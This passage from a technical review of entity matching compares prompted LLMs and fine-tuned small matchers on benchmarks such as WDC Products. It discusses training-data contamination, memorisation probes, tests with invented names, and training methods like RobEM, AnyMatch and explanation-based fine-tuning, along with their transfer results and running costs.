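The estimates for the LLMs are close to their scores on WDC Products, but the models rank in a different order. Claude Opus 4.5 missed 8% of the matches, which lowers its estimated score a lot when most pairs match, but it made the fewest false alarms of the four. The figure for GPT-5.2 Pro is based on only 800 pairs, about ten of which were false alarms. These numbers don't show that performance has reached a limit or that newer models do better than GPT-4o.

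Prompt wording seems to have mattered less than in the earlier studies. An automatic prompt optimiser raised the score of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 by 1.9 points and that of Claude Opus 4.5 by 0.2. But Smith and colleagues started from a carefully written prompt that instructed the model to answer "match" unless it found a contradiction. That default suits a dataset in which three quarters of the pairs match. They didn't try a range of ordinary questions, so the result is weak evidence of how much a careless prompt would lower scores.

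Linking records doesn't always require a language model. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) reports that on North Carolina voters who had changed address, the statistical record-linkage programs fastLink and Splink reached F1 scores of 96.7 and 97.4, and a program that used GPT-5.2 to label pairs of records reached 97.1. On pairs from five other domains, the GPT-5.2 program scored 91.5, while the statistical programs scored 78.4 and 81.5.

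### What "unseen" means for a model trained on the web

For a prompted model, every entity is unseen in the sense used so far, so the label carries no information. What matters is the pretraining text, which could help in different ways depending on what it contains:

| Pretraining text contains | What the model could do with it |
|---|---|
| The benchmark, including its labels | Recall the answer |
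| The records themselves, for example from shop pages | Recognise the wording, perhaps along with other offers for the product |
| Other text about the entity | Know which details set it apart from similar entities |
| Nothing about the entity | Compare the two records and apply general knowledge |

Only the last row is a truly new entity. Contamination usually refers to the first row, where test data has leaked into the training text.

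Memorised labels can't explain GPT-4's result on WDC Products, because the model's training data ended in September 2021 and the benchmark was published in December 2022. Peeters and Bizer chose the benchmark in their earlier study because it was published after the training data of the models they tested. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 have later cutoffs and could have seen the benchmark, yet GPT-4 outscored all three on it. GPT-4's lead over the fine-tuned matchers was also larger on WDC Products than on any of the older datasets, which had been public for years.

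For the next two rows, the dates don't rule out earlier exposure to the products. The offers in WDC Products come from web pages collected in 2020, so GPT-4 may well have trained on some of those pages, or on reviews and manuals for the same products. It scored 89.61 on products it had never been fine-tuned on, but its earlier training data may have covered nearly all of them.

This also complicates the comparison between fine-tuned models. RoBERTa came out in 2019, before anyone collected these pages, while Qwen3 came out in 2025, after both the pages and the benchmark were public. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that contamination could inflate their scores, and argue that comparing designs within one model family reduces the problem. That is reasonable for comparisons between Qwen3 models, but it doesn't cover the comparison with Ditto, where part of Qwen3's 25-point lead on "new" products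 could come from its pretraining data.

This effect may be small, judging by one earlier result. In Pulsone and colleagues' tests, Llama 3.1 scored higher on the benchmark's unseen products than on the others, although the unseen ones are probably less well known. But a related model scored lower on the unseen products.

### Looking for memorised tables

Researchers can look for leaked data by giving a model the beginning of a table and asking it to continue. *Elephants Never Forget* (2024) found that LLMs could reproduce some public tables word for word, and that this can invalidate scores on tasks using those tables. Models memorized the first rows more often than later ones, and larger models memorized more.

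A longer paper with the same main title, *Elephants Never Forget* (2024), describes four such tests and their main limitation. A model that continues a table exactly has almost certainly seen it, but failure is only weak evidence that it hasn't, because nobody knows how often the tests miss a table that was in the training data. *When Large Language Models Know the Table* (2025) reports that tests for exact memory fail to detect contamination in smaller and open models. It proposes asking models to complete rows, or to judge whether a row exists, on both the real table and altered copies, and comparing the results with those of simple statistical methods.

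Such comparisons matter because many tables are easy to guess. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (*Cleaning or Recalling?*, 2026) showed models a header and ten consecutive rows from public tables and asked for the next row. On a table of US hospitals, DeepSeek-V4-Pro correctly gave 47% of the values that didn't appear in the rows it was shown. Most of these were predictable from patterns elsewhere in the table. When the researchers excluded the predictable values, the share fell to 2.1%, or 3 out of 144. It never exceeded 8.5% for any model and table they tested. They found no positive evidence that the models remembered the rows.

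These tables are benchmarks for data cleaning, where a model has to find and correct errors. To answer an entity matching question from memory, a model would have to remember which two records belong together, not just recall a single row. A suitable probe would be to show it one record and ask for the identifier or exact wording of the matching one. If the model supplied details that weren't in the record it was shown, and did so more often for labelled matches than for comparable products outside the benchmark, that would be good evidence of a leak.

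### Familiar and invented names

In their main experiment, Yang and colleagues tested whether knowing the entity helps even if the model hasn't memorised the table. They compared four versions of each table: the original, one with fresh records of real entities, one with invented names made of English words, and one with invented names made of meaningless syllables. The versions with invented names kept the errors in the same places and changed only the values that identify an entity.

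In the hospital table, nearly all the errors consist of a letter replaced by "x". These are the scores for repairing names, addresses and other identifying details, converted to the scale of 0 to 100:

| Model | Original | Fresh records | Names from English words | Names from syllables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 88 | 95 | 50 | 16 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 90 | 93 | 55 | 21 |
| GLM-5.3 | 78 | 83 | 55 | 19 |
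| GPT-6.1-Sol | 94 | 98 | 71 | 62 |

All four models scored slightly higher on fresh records than on the original ones, the opposite of what would be expected if they had memorised the rows. But 33 of the 34 hospitals in the fresh records also appear in the original table. Scores fell sharply on invented hospitals. Testing only on fresh records would have missed this drop, because new records can still describe familiar hospitals.

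Part of the drop is unavoidable, because nobody can restore a missing letter in a meaningless name without seeing the name elsewhere. A table of films provides a better test, because the right answer stays available when the titles are invented. In 190 rows, the release year appears as a range of three years, and the middle one is correct 88% of the time. DeepSeek-V4-Pro picked the right year for 91% of the real films. With the same ranges but invented titles made of English words, its accuracy was 18%, mostly because it chose the first year in the range. It had evidently relied on prior knowledge of the real films, and without that knowledge it didn't infer from the table that the middle year was usually correct.

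For errors that only involve formatting, such as a state name added to the end of a city name, seven of the eight models did not perform significantly worse on invented names.

Matching probably falls between these cases. Both records are in the prompt, so the model can often compare a damaged name with an intact one instead of recalling it. Matching two listings that give the same model number in different formats shouldn't require knowledge of the product. But if one listing gives only a part number and the other only a name and storage size, matching them depends on knowing what the part number stands for. A prompted matcher could do well on such pairs for popular phones and badly for an obscure brand of pump.

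The renaming experiment suggested earlier for fine-tuned matchers would measure this directly, using the same prompt for the real and renamed pairs. Results should be separated for pairs whose records contain all the evidence and pairs that require outside knowledge, since renaming makes some of the second group impossible to solve.

Knowledge of an entity can also cause errors. Yang and colleagues gave well-known films different directors and treated these as the correct values for the table. With the standard prompt, the four commercial models changed 68% to 100% of them back towards the real ones. Explicitly instructing the models to follow the evidence in the table reduced this to 0% to 40%. A matcher with the same tendency might miss a real difference between two records by treating the unfamiliar value as a mistake.

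### Records newer than the model

Products launched after a model's training cutoff or a company's private records would make a more natural test than invented products. None of the comparisons of prompted matchers above tests either one separately. Their data are public, and most of the entities are old enough to have been described online before the model's training ended.

*OpenSanctions Pairs* could support a test by date, because its records show when each entity entered the OpenSanctions database, from May 2019 to November 2025. One could compare a model's accuracy on entities added before and after its training cutoff, after matching the two groups for language, type of record and number of shared fields. Smith and colleagues mention using the dates this way to look for leaks but didn't do it. However, the list an entity came from is typically older than its entry in the database,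 so a politician added in 2025 may have been in the news for decades.

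## Training methods that carry over to new entities

A prompted LLM needs no labelled pairs, but running one on millions of pairs is expensive. A small fine-tuned matcher costs far less to run, so researchers have tried to train one that also works on data without labels. They have changed the loss, the input, the choice of training pairs and the text the model learns to write. On average, the best small model performs as well as GPT-4 at about 1/1,500 of the price, though it does worse on products. Nearly all the evidence comes from cross-dataset tests.

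### A weighted loss and no attribute names

Akbarian Rastaghi, Kamalloo and Rafiei (2022), in *Probing the Robustness of Pre-trained Language Models for Entity Matching*, made three changes to Ditto and called the result RobEM. RobEM leaves out the attribute names, so the model can't depend on a field being called "price". It adds a non-linear layer to the classification head. It also weights the loss, because matches are rare in most training sets:

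$$L = -\,w\,y\log s_\theta - (1-y)\log(1-s_\theta).$$

A weight $w$ above 1 makes errors on matches count more. The Walmart-Amazon training set has 5,568 non-matches and 576 matches, so a $w$ of 9.7 would give the two groups equal influence.

In theory, this does little that a lower threshold wouldn't do. Suppose a model can't tell a certain group of pairs apart, and a share $p$ of them are matches. The score that minimises the weighted loss for this group is

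$$s = \frac{wp}{wp + 1 - p}.$$

With $w = 9.7$, the score passes 0.5 once $p$ exceeds about 9%. An ideally trained unweighted model with a threshold of 0.09 would make the same decisions. Real training doesn't reach this ideal, so the weights may still help the model learn from few matches.

Akbarian Rastaghi and colleagues trained on each of eight datasets and tested on the other seven, for 56 transfer tests. RobEM scored significantly above Ditto in 31 tests and below it in 17. But 14 of the 31 wins came from the two smallest training sets, which contain about 320 pairs of songs and 270 pairs of beers. With the other six training sets, RobEM had 17 significant wins and 17 losses in 42 tests. Because RobEM combines all three changes, the results don't show which of them helped.

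A baseline with no fine-tuning beat both RobEM and Ditto in 13 of the 56 tests. It turns each record into a vector with a pretrained model and labels a pair a match if the two vectors are similar enough.

Data augmentation, such as Ditto's random deletions, helped little with transfer. It raised RobEM's score on 5 of the 8 datasets when the model was trained and tested on the same dataset, but in only 3 of the 56 transfer tests. One likely reason is that a shortened or rearranged record still describes the same entity, so augmentation adds no new products or examples of what separates one product from another.

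RobEM handled format changes within a dataset well. After training with augmentation on the song data, it lost an average of 0.4 points when the researchers shuffled, removed, emptied, added or reformatted columns in the test records, while Ditto lost 1.2.

### Training on many datasets at once

The method in *AnyMatch* leaves the model alone and changes the training pairs. It combines all the labelled datasets available, and prepares each one as follows:

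1. Train an ordinary classifier on the dataset and collect the matches that it wrongly rejects.
2. Take up to 400 matches, starting with these difficult ones, and add twice as many random non-matches. Small datasets go in whole.
3. Add a copy of every pair with the two records in reverse order.
4. Add pairs of single values, such as "February 13 2015" and "13-Feb-15", with equal numbers from matching and non-matching records.

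Each pair of single values gets its label from the pair of records it came from, and that label is sometimes wrong for the values. For example, two different songs by David Guetta would produce a pair in which both values are "David Guetta" but the label is "no".

The original version fine-tunes GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters. It averaged 82.0 across nine datasets, each tested after training on the other eight. Ditto averaged 66.1 in the same kind of test, and GPT-4 scored 86.4 with only a prompt.

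The average overstates GPT-2's performance because three of the nine test sets (beers, restaurants and songs) are very small. The beer set has 14 matches, and GPT-2's score of 96.55 there corresponds to a single mistake. GPT-2 beat GPT-4 by an average of 13 points on these three sets but trailed it by 13 on the six larger ones.

The choice of model mattered more than the selection of pairs. Leaving out the difficult matches, reversed copies and single values together lowered the average by 3.2 points. Replacing GPT-2 with BERT, which Ditto also used in this test, lowered it by 9.0 points, although the input format was designed with GPT-2 in mind. GPT-2 decides through a new classification head here, so its success doesn't depend on keeping the pretrained meanings of "yes" and "no".

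### Small and large models on 11 datasets

*A Deep Dive Into Cross Dataset Entity Matching* extends the comparison to 11 datasets and five random seeds. Each dataset in turn serves as the test, and the fine-tuned matchers train on the other ten. None of the matchers in the table below gets column names. Splitting the published scores into products and everything else gives a clearer picture than the overall average:

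| Matcher | Average F1 | Four product datasets | Seven other datasets | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ditto (BERT) | 72.9 | 58.2 | 81.3 | $0.003 |
| Unicorn | 81.0 | 73.9 | 85.0 | $0.012 |
| AnyMatch (GPT-2) | 81.5 | 64.7 | 91.1 | $0.004 |
| AnyMatch (Llama 3.2) | 87.5 | 76.3 | 93.9 | $0.010 |
| Mixtral, prompted | 73.3 | 61.8 | 79.8 | $0.63 |
| GPT-4o-mini, prompted | 83.9 | 79.8 | 86.2 | $0.075 |
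| GPT-4, prompted | 87.4 | 85.4 | 88.5 | $15 |

The costs are for input text at December 2024 prices. Those for the fine-tuned models are calculated as if the models ran on a rented machine with eight GPUs that is never idle.

Llama 3.2, with 1.3 billion parameters, matches GPT-4 on average, but it trails by 9 points on products and leads by 5 on papers, restaurants, beers, songs and films. The gap is widest on WDC Products, where Llama 3.2 scored 69.4 and GPT-4 scored 89.1. Part of Llama 3.2's lead outside products comes from songs, where GPT-4 scored only 62.9. Adding three random labelled examples from other datasets to the prompt raised GPT-4's score on songs to 73.2.

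Training on many datasets is not enough by itself. Ditto scored 43.1 on WDC Products after training on ten other datasets, while a Ditto trained only on Abt-Buy scored 48.7 on the same benchmark in transfer tests by Peeters and colleagues. The two versions used different base models, but there is no sign that the nine extra datasets helped.

The paper concludes that choosing good training data matters more than designing a special model, but its results give this only limited support. AnyMatch with GPT-2 beat Unicorn, which has a more elaborate architecture, by half a point, less than the variation between runs. With T5, AnyMatch scored 78.6 and lost to Unicorn. The winning Llama 3.2 version kept only the label balancing and skipped the search for difficult matches and the pairs of single values. A better pretrained model seems to explain its lead at least as well as the choice of training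 data does.

Contamination could also have helped some models, since all the datasets were public. The researchers searched the web text used to pretrain T5 for the sites that host the datasets and found none. They couldn't run this check for GPT-2 or the OpenAI models.

### Learning to explain the label

A label contains very little information about why two records match. In *Learning from Natural Language Explanations for Generalizable Entity Matching*, Wadhwa, Krishnan and colleagues (2024) therefore added a reason to each training pair. They gave a larger model, Mistral-7B or Alpaca, the two records and the correct label, and asked it to explain the label in a sentence or two. For two hard drives from the same series, for example, the explanation might be that one has 3 TB and the other is meant for network storage.

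They then fine-tuned FlanT5-base, a small text-generating model, to produce the label and the explanation. With the label first, as in their examples, the loss for a pair $x$ is

$$L = -\log P(\text{label} \mid x) - \sum_t \log P(e_t \mid x, \text{label}, e_{<t}),$$

where $e_t$ is the next piece of the explanation and $e_{<t}$ is everything before it. In this order, the model commits to an answer before it writes any explanation, so the explanation can't improve that answer at test time. The benefit has to come from training. To predict "3 TB", the model's internal vectors must preserve the storage size, even if it could have got the label right without it.

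Wadhwa and colleagues ran 28 transfer tests between datasets or product categories. They also retrained FlanT5 on damaged explanations to see what mattered. Averaging their published scores gives:

| What the model learns to write | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Label only | 59.4 |
| Label and explanation from Mistral-7B | 73.8 |
| The same, with half the words deleted at random | 70.0 |
| The same, with half the words masked | 70.3 |
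| Label and one general sentence for the whole dataset | 64.6 |
| Label and random English words | 58.2 |

The random words didn't help, so extra text alone isn't enough. Explanations with half their words missing kept most of the gain, so well-formed sentences aren't essential. About two thirds of the gain disappeared when every pair got the same general sentence, which suggests that the details of the particular records matter most. However, Wadhwa and colleagues say their experiments don't settle which aspects of the explanations are useful.

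F1 rose in all 28 tests, by 4 to 24 points, but a large gain doesn't always make a matcher usable. FlanT5's F1 rose from 21 to 45 when it was trained on songs and tested on the software in the Amazon-Google dataset, where always answering "match" would score about 18.

Wadhwa and colleagues also tested whether the models relied too heavily on shared words. They took 300 matching pairs from Abt-Buy and changed a detail in each so that it no longer matched, such as turning "128G" into "32G". The model trained on labels alone rejected 71 of the altered pairs, and the one trained on explanations rejected 164. This is good evidence that training on explanations helps a model compare items more closely, although the better model still wrongly accepted 136 pairs.

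Mistral-7B took 2 to 5 seconds to generate each explanation, so 2,500 training pairs would take about one and a half to three and a half hours on the same hardware.

### Fine-tuning large models on one dataset

Explanations of this kind did less for larger models. Steiner, Peeters and Bizer (2024), in *Fine-tuning Large Language Models for Entity Matching*, tried several types on models that can already match records from a prompt. They started by fine-tuning four LLMs on 2,500 labelled pairs from the hardest version of WDC Products, without explanations. Compared with the same models before fine-tuning, F1 changed as follows:

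| Model | WDC Products | Three other product datasets | Two datasets of papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +15.8 | +13.3 | −5.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −2.5 | +2.6 | −8.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | +1.8 | +2.8 | −10.2 |
| GPT-4o | +5.4 | −0.2 | +4.1 |

Llama 8B, the smallest model, gained the most, partly because it started so low. Its F1 on WDC Products was 53.4 before fine-tuning, compared with 81.6 for GPT-4o-mini. Some of the improvement could come from learning how to answer the question, but the model must also have learned something specific to products. Training on papers should also teach it how to answer, yet that training lowered its scores on products by 1.1 points on average.

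Three of the four models got worse at matching papers. For GPT-4o-mini, this depended heavily on the training set. When Steiner and colleagues trained it on Abt-Buy, Walmart-Amazon or Amazon-Google instead of WDC Products, its scores on papers rose by an average of 0.6 points. Many pairs in WDC Products are two products that differ only slightly, so training on it may make a model too strict for papers, where the same article can appear with its authors' names and venue written differently. Llama 8B got worse at matching papers whichever of the four product datasets it was trained on.

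Peeters and colleagues had found a similar contrast in an earlier experiment. Their fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini kept its general matching ability, while Llama models lost some of theirs. Steiner and colleagues' results suggest that GPT-4o-mini keeps this ability only when it is fine-tuned on certain training sets.

To compare methods, they measure how much of the possible improvement on a new dataset a model achieves:

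$$\text{Transfer gain} = \frac{F_{\text{transfer}} - F_0}{F_{\text{target}} - F_0}.$$

$F_0$ is the model's F1 before fine-tuning, $F_{\text{transfer}}$ its F1 after training on another dataset, and $F_{\text{target}}$ its F1 after training on the target dataset. Unlike the retention measure described earlier, this measure excludes what the model could already do before fine-tuning.

Trained on labels alone, Llama 8B achieved 72% of the possible improvement on the other product datasets. Adding explanations in the style of Wadhwa and colleagues raised its score on WDC Products by 4 points but lowered the 72% to 55%, and longer explanations lowered it to 51%. For GPT-4o-mini, the short explanations turned a 13% gain on the other datasets into a loss.

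Structured explanations, which follow a more rigid format, worked better. For each attribute, they list the two values, how similar they are and how important the attribute is. They raised the transfer gain to 91% for Llama 8B and 23% for GPT-4o-mini. They also helped Llama 70B on WDC Products, but GPT-4o did worse with them than with labels alone, scoring 83.2 rather than 87.1. On papers, Llama 8B still scored lower than it had before fine-tuning. When Steiner and colleagues left out the importance values, it scored slightly higher than before fine-tuning.

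### More pairs or better pairs

Steiner and colleagues also varied the training pairs for Llama 8B, this time without explanations. The average F1 scores were:

| Training pairs | WDC Products | Three other product datasets | Two datasets of papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.4 | 49.3 | 76.6 |
| 2,500 from WDC Products | 69.2 | 62.6 | 71.0 |
| About 20,000 from WDC Products | 72.1 | 54.5 | 67.7 |
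| The 2,006 of the 2,500 that GPT-4o-mini labels correctly | 73.9 | 63.0 | 77.6 |
| The 608 of the 2,500 that GPT-4o finds "interesting" | 72.4 | 63.3 | 71.3 |
| The 2,500 plus filtered pairs written by GPT-4o | 74.0 | 66.7 | 71.1 |
| The 2,500 plus pairs similar to the model's errors | 74.4 | 64.6 | 58.7 |

Training on eight times as many pairs from the same benchmark raised the score on that benchmark by 3 points but lowered the score on other products by 8. The larger set added no new products. A set of 608 well-chosen pairs did as well on WDC Products and much better elsewhere. The paper does not report how much scores vary between runs, so differences of a point or two may be chance, but the 8-point drop is less likely to be.

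Training on pairs written by GPT-4o carried over best to other products. GPT-4o received a real pair as an example and wrote one matching pair and three non-matching pairs of the same kind. Many of its labels were wrong, so the pairs had to be filtered.

The same filtering harmed GPT-4o-mini. After training only on pairs it already labelled correctly, its F1 on the three other product datasets was 10 points lower than without fine-tuning. This may be because the filter removes every pair that could have corrected GPT-4o-mini's mistakes. Llama 8B, in contrast, learns from a stronger model's judgements when it trains on the filtered pairs. AnyMatch does the reverse of this filtering and looks for matches that a weaker classifier gets wrong.

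### New entities, new shops and new domains

These studies use "domain" in different ways. Wadhwa and colleagues treat cameras and shoes as separate domains, while Steiner and colleagues put all products in one domain and papers in another. The studies' results therefore don't contradict each other, because explanations can help a model transfer from cameras to shoes without helping it transfer from products to papers.

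Training on one dataset works best when the model is then applied to new shops that sell similar products, especially for a small LLM with a low starting score. Moving to another domain is riskier because some of the learned rules may no longer apply, and the model cannot identify which. Training on ten datasets from several domains seems to reduce that risk. Llama 3.2 averaged 93.9 on the non-product datasets, some of which, such as the beer and song datasets, had no counterpart in its training data.

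*A Deep Dive Into Cross Dataset Entity Matching* concludes that having a training dataset from the same domain makes a negligible difference. It subtracts GPT-3.5's scores to adjust for difficulty, then compares the six datasets that share a domain with another dataset to the five that don't. With so few datasets, this comparison would detect only a large effect. A more direct test would be to remove the other product datasets from training and check whether the score on WDC Products falls.

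None of these studies isolates the effect of new entities. WDC Products includes test sets built for this purpose, but nobody appears to have run RobEM, AnyMatch or the explanation methods on all of them. The closest evidence comes from Pulsone and colleagues, who found that mixing in other product categories improved results on new products when the number of training pairs stayed the same.

Most of the more successful methods train the model on many different entities, with a limited number of pairs for each source, so memorising individual entities is less useful. Ditto's result on WDC Products shows that this variety helps only if the pretrained model can make use of it. Explanations may work differently, by making the model keep details it could ignore if it were trained on labels alone.

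### Choosing a method and paying for it

A developer without labels for the target data can prompt an LLM or fine-tune a small model on public datasets. With some labels, fine-tuning on the target data becomes possible too. Product titles make short inputs of about 76 tokens per pair, which gives these approximate costs at 2024 prices:

| Method | Training cost | Cost per million pairs |
|---|---|---|
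| GPT-4o-mini, prompted | none | $12 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | none | $200 |
| GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned on 2,500 pairs | $5.52 | $24 |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned on 2,500 pairs | $46 | $300 |
| Llama 3.2, fine-tuned on many datasets | GPU time | under $1 |

Newer models have since replaced these, so the ratios are more useful than the amounts. Longer records would also raise every figure.

For a few thousand pairs, prompting a strong model is the obvious choice if someone has checked the prompt, because the price hardly matters at that scale and prompted models did best on products. For the 11 million employer pairs that Li and colleagues had left after blocking, GPT-4o would cost about $2,200 and Llama 3.2 about $8. That makes the small model very attractive if the records resemble those in public datasets. *A Deep Dive Into Cross Dataset Entity Matching* also recommends the small model when enough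 labelled data from other sources is available, and GPT-4o-mini when it isn't.

Fine-tuning on one dataset makes most sense for a source the matcher will keep working on, particularly one with its own labelling conventions. Training GPT-4o-mini on pairs from Amazon-Google raised its score on that dataset from 59.2 to 80.3, but lowered its score on WDC Products by almost 8 points. A company with several catalogues should therefore test the model on each of them. Labelling is likely to cost more than training, since 2,500 pairs at 30 seconds each take about 21 hours to label.

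In *Can LLMs Clean Up Your Mess?*, a survey of data preparation, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report that researchers are moving away from LLMs fine-tuned for a single task. Researchers now more often adapt the input to a general model, or train a smaller model on an LLM's reasoning, as Wadhwa and colleagues did.

Another way to combine the two is to run a small matcher on every pair and send only the low-confidence pairs to an LLM, which *AnyMatch* proposes as future work. If 5% of the 11 million employer pairs went to GPT-4o, the cost would fall from about $2,200 to under $120. This works only if the small matcher has low confidence on the pairs it gets wrong. A matcher that has learned to accept any two films with the same title will match different films that share a title with high confidence, so those errors won't be sent to the LLM.
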